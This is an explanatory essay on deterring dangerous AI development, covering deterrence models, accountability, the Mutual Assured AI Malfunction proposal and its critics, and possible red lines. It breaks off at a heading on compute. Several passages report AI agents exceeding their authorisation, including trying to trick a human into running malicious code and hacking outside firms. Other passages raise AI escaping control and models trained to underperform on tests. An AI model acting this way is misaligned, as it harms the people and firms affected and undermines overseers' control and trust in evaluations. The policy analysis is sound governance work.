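# Deterrence and Distributed Accountability in the Governance of Dangerous AI

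## What deterrence and accountability mean for dangerous AI

Deterrence and accountability are two ways of restraining someone nobody fully controls. Deterrence discourages an act by making the actor expect it to fail or to do them more harm than good. Accountability requires people to explain their actions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. Most deterrence theory comes from the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and much accountability theory comes from the study of public administration. Writers on AI governance have borrowed both because no world authority can enforce a ban on the most dangerous AI work, and an authority strong enough to do so would itself be hard to restrain.

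### The capabilities and the actors

Four capabilities recur in these proposals. Large-scale cyberattack is the easiest to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular, records that this newer OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

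Whether AI can help people make biological weapons is harder to test safely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) begin with the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite having little expertise. They worry that AI could give a similar group expert advice on pathogens, and they note that some AI systems without safeguards already outperform human experts on many virology benchmarks.

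Fully automated AI research is the capability that matters most to the deterrence proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research and development done entirely by AI systems, with each generation building the next. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace; 10,000 copies would do roughly the work of a million researchers. Even a tenfold overall speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year, which could give one state a lasting lead over all others or outpace the safeguards meant to keep the systems under control.

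Systems that escape control are the remaining danger, and small cases have already occurred. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in tests by the UK institute, including an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents have also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so newer models do not necessarily behave worse.

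Deterrence and accountability could restrain states, companies or the AI systems themselves. Private companies build most AI systems, though a state may run its own project or protect a company's. These restraints mostly don't apply to terrorist groups. For them, Hendrycks and colleagues prescribe nonproliferation, which means preventing them from getting advanced chips and the files of trained models.

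### Denial, punishment and the basic condition

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening harm to whoever commits it. Sabotage that wrecks a rival's AI project is denial. A threat to the rival's trade or power grid is punishment, because it would hurt the rival even if the project succeeded.

Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes the choice facing the other side as a comparison of two expected values, one for defiance and one for compliance. Let b be the gain from a successful act, q the chance that someone blocks it, r the chance that punishment follows, c the cost of that punishment, and s the value of holding back. The actor holds back when

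(1 − q)b − rc < s

Denial raises q, while punishment works through r and c. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) formally models the same split, with a defender who must divide limited resources between disrupting an attacker's forces and damaging what the attacker's civilians value.

Take b = 100 and s = 10. If nobody threatens punishment, q must exceed 0.9 before the actor gives up. If q is only 0.5, the attempt is still worth 50, and punishment has to remove more than 40 of that. With r = 0.5, c must therefore exceed 80. Other combinations show how quickly the burden shifts:

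| Chance that someone blocks the act (q) | Punishment needed if r = 0.5 | Punishment needed if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 180 | above 900 |
| 0.5 | above 80 | above 400 |
| 0.8 | above 20 | above 100 |
| above 0.9 | none | none |

The size of the prize, b, matters just as much. If b is 1,000, denial alone deters only when q is above 0.99, and with both chances at 0.5, the punishment must exceed 980 to deter.

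Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* gives an older formula by Alexander George, under which deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage it expects to suffer and B its benefit. This is the same condition with two simplifications. One response both blocks and punishes, so q and r become a single number p, and holding back is worth nothing. With B = 100 and p = 0.5, C + R must exceed 100. Valuing restraint at 10 lowered this threshold to 80, because a punishment that is imposed half the time must be twice as large as the value of restraint it replaces.

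Increasing the adversary's payoff from restraint (s) reduces the punishment needed to deter it. In the example, raising s from 10 to 30 halves that punishment, from 80 to 40. Schaub finds that the literature has neglected s, but he reports that American military doctrine told commanders both to threaten an adversary and to persuade it that restraint would leave it with an acceptable outcome.

The value of s can also be negative, which means that the actor would rather try and fail than do nothing. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study, reports that Soviet leaders in 1979 feared losing Afghanistan from their camp so much that they played down the risks of invading it. Denial alone cannot deter an actor with a negative s, even at q = 1, so the deterrer has to threaten punishment or change what doing nothing would mean for the actor.

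All of these quantities are estimates made by the party whose conduct is at issue. Japan went to war in 1941 despite strong evidence that it would lose, and the RAND study treats that decision as a leading example of a government discounting the risks it faced. Threats can also backfire by frightening their target. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to deter an American attempt at regime change that he believed was coming, and Schaub considers this a serious error.

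Glenn Snyder, the Cold War theorist whom Yamashita discusses, thought that threats of punishment and threats of denial differ in how believable they are. A state that threatens massive punishment may hesitate to deliver it because the other side can strike back, so the chance of follow-through tends to be low even when the threatened damage is enormous. Denial does less damage, but the deterrer is likelier to carry it out, and the target can more easily predict what will happen. The RAND study adds that forces already in place are evidence of a will to use them, whereas a threat to punish depends on guesses about intentions. In practice, most strategies mix the two.

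Mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, relied almost entirely on punishment. Each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and neither could build a shield that would stop the missiles, so q was close to zero and deterrence depended on r and c. When c is the loss of one's country, r can be tiny. With b = 100, s = 10 and c = 100,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of retaliation is enough. But since neither side would start a nuclear war, each was freer to provoke the other with conventional forces, and Western Europeans doubted that Washington would risk its own cities for theirs. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Hendrycks and colleagues use the standoff as the model for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states hold back from bids for AI dominance because rivals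 would sabotage them.

### Seven conditions for a threat to work

An actor may face a threat that is large enough on paper and still go ahead, because it doubts the threat or expects nobody to notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has published a checklist that covers these gaps. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

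1. The actor cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, a stated threshold whose crossing triggers a response.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. The deterrer's will to carry it out, despite the costs to itself, is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the actor's potential net gain.
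7. The actor is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates the terms with Taiwan. China is the party to deter, the United States is the deterrer, and the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack. The threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic consequences. An invasion fleet is hard to hide or mistake for anything else, so the conditions about the red line are fairly easy to meet, and the main doubt is whether the United States would carry out its threat. To be responsive, a government only has to weigh consequences, not be perfectly rational, and a cautious one may hold back even when attacking has the higher expected value.

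A high q is hard to reach because several items on the checklist must all hold. Suppose the deterrer has a 0.9 probability of noticing a crossing, a 0.8 probability of acting if it notices, and a 0.7 probability of succeeding if it acts. Then q is the product of the three, about 0.5. For q to exceed 0.9, the three probabilities would have to average about 0.97.

### What makes an actor accountable

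People use "accountability" for almost anything good in an institution, and that broad sense is useless for checking whether a given company or government is accountable. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposes a narrow definition that most later writers on AI have adopted in some form. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, divides the relationship into actor, forum, standards, process and implications, and holds that it exists only when all five are present.

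The European Union's handling of the hacking incidents contains each part of accountability. OpenAI and Anthropic are the actors, and the European Commission is the forum. The standard is the EU's AI rules, which are facing enforcement for the first time, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies have sent replies, which the EU was assessing in early December 2026, and the possible consequence is a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales. Merely publishing an account of the incidents would have been transparency, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability because publication alone doesn't put anyone in particular in a position to question and judge the companies.

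He also requires that consequences be possible, though they need not come from the forum itself. Many audit offices can only expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction.

That requirement ties accountability to deterrence. An actor that expects questions, judgement and a penalty faces a higher r, and Bovens observes that many actors adjust their policies because they expect a bad verdict. But the judgement comes after the conduct, so the process suits conduct that leaves someone alive and able to judge it, such as a skipped safety test or a concealed incident. It offers little against a catastrophe that destroys the forum. For the worst dangers, actors therefore have to be held accountable for the steps that lead up to them.

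People who all favour accountability can disagree about who should answer to whom. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites the finding that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. An AI company can likewise satisfy its investors without being accountable to strangers. Writers also disagree about whether an AI system can itself be accountable. Lechterman reports that the philosophers Floridi and Sanders think such a system cannot be blameworthy but can still be accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Kun doubts that today's systems meet the earlier requirements, because a forum often cannot question them or rely on their answers.

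### When several parties share the task

Kun's historical example of accountability, clause 61 of Magna Carta (1215), is also an example of shared accountability. The clause had the English barons elect twenty-five of their number to hold the king to the charter. Any four of them could bring a complaint and demand redress, backed by the military force of the whole body. No baron could have disciplined the king alone, and because the role was shared, the king could not escape scrutiny by winning over one of them.

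If five overseers work independently and each has a 0.3 chance of catching a violation, their combined chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. If every detection leads to punishment, the punishment needed in the earlier example, with q at 0.5, falls from about 133 with one overseer to about 48 with five. *Redundant Accountability*, a study of public agencies that report on the same conduct to several bodies, notes that people usually see such duplication as a costly problem, but that it may make oversight of complex systems more reliable. The calculation fails if the overseers share a blind spot. For example, if all five read the same company-written report, their chance of catching a violation is closer to that of a single overseer.

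When oversight is divided, forums can apply different criteria and reach different verdicts on the same conduct, which Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes". A company that keeps its model secret might satisfy a security agency but fail an outside evaluator's review. Punishment can also become less likely as the number of overseers grows, if each leaves the burden of acting to another or if none is allowed to act without the others.

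The "problem of many hands" arises on the other side of the relationship, when so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Bovens sets out four responses: hold the organisation liable as a single body, hold its head responsible for everyone, hold any member responsible for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He thinks judging each person individually is the fairest, while holding the organisation liable spares the forum from tracing who did what. AI makes this tracing harder because, as Lechterman points out, the outcome may depend on countless people and on machines that act in ways none of them foresaw.

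Stronger accountability can make conduct worse. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, analyse cases in which a rational but poorly informed overseer rewards bad actions over good ones. For instance, an overseer who judges AI companies by the number of incidents they report favours a company that has stopped looking for them. Adding more overseers who use the same measure would only strengthen the incentive to stop looking.

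## How threats of mutual sabotage are meant to prevent a bid for AI dominance

No world authority can restrain the United States and China, so each has to rely on what it can do to the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a strategy on this situation in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task, and that a state which expects sabotage will not try to build it. They call this standoff MAIM. A "maiming attack" is a state's attempt to disrupt a rival's AI project.

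### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival can control it. An uncontrolled system endangers everyone, including the state that built it, while a controlled one could give its owner new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and think that a state that alone had superintelligence might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. They add that promises of peaceful use would not help, since an American promise would not reassure Russia.

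Better safety work in one country therefore does little to reassure other countries. Suppose a state would lose 80 if a rival dominated it and 100 if the rival's AI escaped control. With a 30% chance of escape, the state's expected loss is 86. If the rival's engineers cut that chance to 5%, the expected loss is still 81.

Critics doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that China stayed only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, that it could probably steal an American model, and that well-protected nuclear forces would still deter an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who similarly thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts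 to neutralise a nuclear deterrent.

This dispute is about how large the gap between rivals could become. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself bring supremacy, which depends on how far apart the two sides' capabilities are. A commenter who defended the MAIM paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article agreed, but argued that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If automated research runs at ten times the normal pace, a six-month lag equals five years of ordinary progress. Mazarr, by contrast, thinks that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, he argues that discoveries will still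 take years to test and manufacture, so no single moment will offer total dominance.

The next premise is that AI projects are easy to damage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a leading project needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company would rather spend on staying ahead. People disagree separately about whether an attack would stop a project or only delay it.

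States must also be willing to exploit the weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja think this takes little foresight, because intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber commands already prepare attacks on it. As precedents, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But those were all attacks on weapons programmes. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments regard AI training as normal and legitimate, and would regard a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

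The last premise is that the expectation of sabotage restrains everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that stopping its own programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to a maiming attack, so the state has little reason to stop. If so, restraint is worth no more than failure in the condition given earlier, (1 − q)b − rc < s. With s at 0 and no threat of punishment, bidding for a prize of 100 still has a positive expected gain at any q below 1.

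The threat can work only if restraint leaves a state better off than a failed attempt would. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones and threaten only the destabilising ones. If a state that holds back keeps ordinary commercial AI worth 30, which it would lose in a maiming attack, q has to exceed only 0.7. The vulnerability also has to be mutual. A state gains nothing by giving up its own bid if its rival continues, but being able to sabotage the rival gives it some assurance that both will hold back.

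Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful against a rival it does not deter. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose a less dangerous route than a recursion. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real, but they only slow a race that deterrence has failed to prevent.

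### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of responses ranging from mild and secret to severe and open. The first is espionage. It damages nothing, but every later decision depends on what a state knows about its rival's project. The next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders degrade the training of a model. Since training often goes wrong by itself, the victim may not realise that anyone interfered.

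The next step is an overt cyberattack on a data centre or its power and cooling, which the victim would recognise as an attack. Physical attacks on data centres are a further escalation, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they will probably be unnecessary. In dire circumstances, a state might go further and threaten things unrelated to AI. This last step is deterrence by punishment, while all the earlier ones are deterrence by denial.

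Hendrycks and Khoja want states to apply pressure in steps, with the milder steps serving partly to show a rival their growing alarm and their readiness to go further. The commenter who defended the paper says that stealing a rival's trained model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two sides without destroying anything.

Deterrence becomes more dangerous if the milder forms of sabotage stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and would have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and risking a war.

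### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja call the situation without agreed measures a "default regime of unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack when they see fit. The paper's recommendations are meant to make that situation more predictable.

States should have a clear escalation ladder, so that each knows in advance how its rivals would respond to a dangerous project and does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Barnett and Scher add that the ladder should have no large jumps in severity and should include ways to de-escalate. For example, they suggest a state could show that its strikes would hit only data centres, never population centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to develop more ways of disabling AI projects by cyberattack, because a state with good options short of missiles has less reason to launch them.

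**Data centres far from cities.** During the Cold War, the superpowers placed many missile silos away from large populations. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the same for large data centres, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. This could also make the threat of attack more believable, since a government may hesitate to strike a building in the middle of a city. But because remote sites make an attack easier to contemplate, a mistaken attack may become more likely, even though it would do less harm.

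**No fortification.** The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, because a state that could shield itself from retaliation might feel free to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues take the treaty as a model for an agreement between states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage. The commenter who defended the paper thinks states could impose some of this openness without a treaty, for instance by threatening to sabotage any project that starts building a large underground data centre.

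Leaving projects exposed conflicts with another part of the paper's strategy, keeping trained models away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher point out that security has to be strong enough to stop non-state groups from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what a project is doing and sabotage it. The range of security levels that meets both conditions is narrow, and it shrinks as AI makes small groups better at hacking.

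**Inspection.** If states could check one another's projects, they would have less reason to act on rumours. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections in which AI systems would confirm that a project keeps to its declared limits without revealing its code or other secrets. Chips that report their location would help inspectors decide which sites to visit. Barnett and Scher see a precedent in the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory.

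**Joint off-switches.** A joint off-switch would let several parties act together to shut down computing facilities. A state that could help switch off a dangerous project would have less need to hack or bomb it. This is the most cooperative of the measures and the furthest from the original threat of sabotage, because the project's owner has to agree to it and help install it.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last forever. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can adopt arrangements they can verify. They argue that governments will not rush to accept inspection without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would give them one. If humanity later decides to attempt an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues want it to happen slowly, in a controlled environment with extensive preparation and oversight, and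 without a race forcing anyone to accept high risks.

### The alternatives and a precursor

The paper combines deterrence with two other policies, nonproliferation and competitiveness, and compares the whole with three strategies that it rejects.

Under a hands-off strategy, governments would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Terrorists could obtain dangerous capabilities as easily as anyone else, and nothing would prevent a recursion. Under a voluntary moratorium, states would stop development, either immediately or when tests reveal hazardous abilities such as advanced hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this unrealistic because armed forces want those abilities and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

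The remaining strategy is monopoly, in which one state races to superintelligence and uses it to control what everyone else may build. Rendall and colleagues describe official support for this strategy in Washington, where the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 that the government start a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would try to stop such a project, and that its size and visibility would invite sabotage even though it was meant to make sabotage irrelevant.

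The idea of backing limits on AI with force is older than MAIM. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an end to all large training runs, including those by governments and armies. He wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". But he wanted force to uphold an international ban, and he insisted that nobody should frame the matter as a conflict between national interests. Under MAIM, each state instead attacks to protect its own interests, and most AI development remains permissible.

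Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, describe a close relative of MAIM that they call "Threat of Sabotage". Countries keep AI capabilities low by threatening to interfere with one another's projects, and this could happen without any agreement. It is one of four futures that Barnett and Scher compare. "Off Switch and Halt" means that countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work together and eventually use them. In the "US National Project" the American government races for control, and "Light-Touch" resembles the present. They rate the danger of each as follows:

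| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Harmful lock-in" means that the world gets stuck in bad conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are judgements by two researchers who openly favour a halt, but they show that someone can accept much of the reasoning behind MAIM and still consider the result too dangerous. Barnett and Scher think a standoff between states would reduce the pressure to race, but that a country might still build a misaligned AI for economic reasons.

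They say that stability depends on how well countries can see and sabotage one another's AI work, and on the breakout time, which is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Detection and response together have to take less time than a breakout. If a breakout takes six months, and a rival needs four months to notice it and three to stop it, the rival acts a month too late. Monitoring that cuts detection to one month would leave two months to spare. Countries could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. That may not be enough if AI systems can already automate research. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might have to delete such systems, which would be hard to verify.

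### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made mutual assured destruction (MAD) work, and find that AI lacks each of them or may lack it:

| What nuclear deterrence has | The situation with AI |
|---|---|
| A clear red line, since a nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| Attacks that the victim can see coming | Projects may be secret, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
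| Certainty about who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack |
| Retaliatory forces that survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether the means to hit back would survive |
| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild or move its project |
| Weapons that are unlikely to escape control | An AI system might escape control |
| A shared understanding of all this | Governments do not yet operate on these principles |

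Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics who rely on this list judge MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on preemption, in which a state disables a project before it becomes a weapon, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore does not require retaliatory forces that can survive a first strike. It does not require attribution either, because the likelihood of sabotage can deter a state that does not know who would carry it out. The critics had some reason to read MAIM as a threat of retaliation, since Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that destabilising projects should "provoke retaliation".

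The reply deals well with retaliation but only partly with attribution. Anonymous sabotage can make a project fail, but it works poorly as a message. If attacks on the lower rungs of the ladder are supposed to make clear to a rival who is alarmed and about what, the rival has to know who attacked.

Preemption also depends more than retaliation does on clear red lines and good visibility. A government that plans to retaliate can wait for an unmistakable attack, but one that plans to preempt has to act on an estimate of what its rival is about to build, which may be wrong. The commenter who defended the paper conceded that poor visibility and doubts about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than MAD, but did not think either was a serious problem while security was weak and there were few large data centres.

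The earlier calculations also show that the threat of destroying a country can deter even when retaliation is very unlikely, whereas denial alone deters only if it is likely to succeed. MAIM therefore leaves much less room than nuclear deterrence for doubt about whether states would follow through, unless they add heavy punishments to the sabotage.

Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. In his view, peace held because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM makes first strikes the normal means of enforcement. He thinks that constant readiness to attack on ambiguous evidence would make both sides jumpy. He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each hide, disperse and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing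 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled attack, however fast AI progresses.

Both camps can claim a Cold War precedent, because nuclear stability required missiles to survive an attack and cities to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI projects like the cities, which should stay exposed, while Mazarr treats them like the missiles, which should be protected. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, protecting every project lets the winner of the race finish undisturbed and gain that advantage. But exposing every project creates a new reason for war if superintelligence would not be decisive.

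### What states will do and what they should do

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper never makes clear whether it is predicting a standoff or recommending one. The commenter who defended it admitted that this could have been clearer, then separated the two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can spy on and cripple rival AI projects, and have reason to do so when they fear a large gap or a loss of control. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even as technology changes, for example by keeping their computing power concentrated and visible.

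In the TIME article, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected MAIM to become "the default regime" and urged the United States to announce that it would act against destabilising projects, to expand its ability to launch cyberattacks and to watch rival programmes more closely.

The evidence for the descriptive claim is thin so far. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that American leaders assume they can stay ahead, and that most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Neither attitude suggests a government preparing to sabotage its rival to survive. There are signs of growing alarm. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, notes that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure.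 But MAIM requires a stronger belief, that the United States is about to achieve permanent dominance.

A state might also accept the prediction but reject the advice. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the United States could threaten massive retaliation for any maiming attack, fortify its projects and conceal their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines, and it would keep an American victory possible. Accepting MAIM would mean giving up that chance and preserving the present balance of power, which some Americans would see as yielding to blackmail.

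The case for adopting Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as policy depends heavily on the prediction that states will sabotage one another's AI projects anyway. If they will, a clear escalation ladder, remote data centres and inspections can only make the conflict safer, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that many complaints about MAIM are really about a race to superintelligence. If states would otherwise leave one another's projects alone, a public doctrine of sabotage could create the danger it is meant to manage. Inspection and agreed limits are useful in either case, so governments could begin with those before deciding whether to threaten sabotage.

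## Choosing red lines and detecting when they are crossed

A state that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects has to specify which projects it means and detect when a rival starts one. A red line close to superintelligence permits most AI work, but rivals would need detailed inside knowledge of a project to tell that it had crossed the line, and they would then have little time to act. An earlier line gives them more time and is easier for outsiders to monitor, but it also prohibits a lot of harmless work. The main candidates for a red line are fully automated AI research, a specific capability that a model shows in tests, and a set amount of compute.

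| Where the line falls | What a rival could observe | Warning before a decisive lead | How small steps could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Little from outside; research logs and staff roles, through spies or inspectors | Days to years, depending on how much research speeds up | Automate one more task at a time and keep a token human role |
| A tested capability | What released models can do; almost nothing about unreleased ones | Uncertain, since a model may have the ability before anyone tests for it | Stop just below the passing score, then add tools or further training |
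| An amount of compute or chips | Factories, shipments, data centres and power supplies | Possibly years for a limit on chips; sometimes only days for a limit on one training run | Split up runs, scatter chips, use more efficient methods |

### Fully automated AI research

Hendrycks and Khoja set the red line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems autonomously develop better AI systems. They think this would clearly justify disruption. But a data centre full of AI research agents has the same kinds of chips, buildings and power lines as one that serves customers, so the evidence is mostly inside the company, in its records and in what work its staff still do rather than leave to AI.

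Even with that evidence, nobody could easily name the day the company crossed the line. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Performance varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run trained models. OpenAI still considers humans central to the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

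Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has fully automated its research, but it is hard to say which is closer. OpenAI counts tasks that its researchers chose to delegate, while Google DeepMind counts code changes. OpenAI's success rate could also fall while its agents improved, if researchers gave them harder tasks. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, but Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measure of effort shows how long agents run, not what they discover.

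A simple model shows why the last few steps matter most. Suppose AI does a share *a* of research work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast as before. Suppose also that a project is three years of ordinary research from a decisive lead.

| Share of research automated (a) | Speed of research | Time left for rivals to act |
|---|---|---|
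| 50% | 2 times normal | 18 months |
| 90% | 10 times normal | 3.6 months |
| 99% | 100 times normal | 11 days |

Real research would speed up less than this, because experiments also need time on scarce chips. (OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, not a value of *a*.) Still, raising *a* from 90% to 99% might look to outsiders like a few people changing jobs, and it cuts the warning time from months to days.

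This helps explain a dispute about timing. In his paper for MIRI, Abecassis cites people who think a recursion could run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Both views could be right about different projects, depending on how much human work remains when the rival first notices.

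Abecassis also worries about "salami slicing", in which an actor advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. Automated research suits this tactic because AI's contribution grows gradually anyway. A company could also keep one employee to approve each experiment, so that its research never counted as "fully" automated.

### A tested capability

Governments could instead set the line at something a model can do, such as carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. A test gives a government concrete evidence of whether a model has crossed the line. If a foreign company sells access to a model, the government can buy access and run the test itself. It cannot do that with a model the company keeps for internal use, and a bid for dominance would probably rely on such a model.

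Abecassis gives three reasons why capability lines are hard to set even for a developer that wants to respect them:

- Capabilities advance together. A model that a company trains to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so the line would have to restrict a wide range of ordinary work.
- Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, for example, finding flaws in software. They could cross the line by accident.
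- A model can improve after its main training, through further training or through software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. A model that passed inspection in the spring might cross the line in the autumn.

Testing is also becoming a less reliable guide. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, report that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

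A test score is of little use as a red line unless the rules also fix how much effort goes into the test. Suppose governments had set the line at 100 of Irregular's 226 cyber challenges, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86. A model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge in one attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, so its owner could cross the line by paying for more attempts, without further training. The rules would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the budget. Even then, a developer could train its model to do badly on the test.

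### Compute and chips

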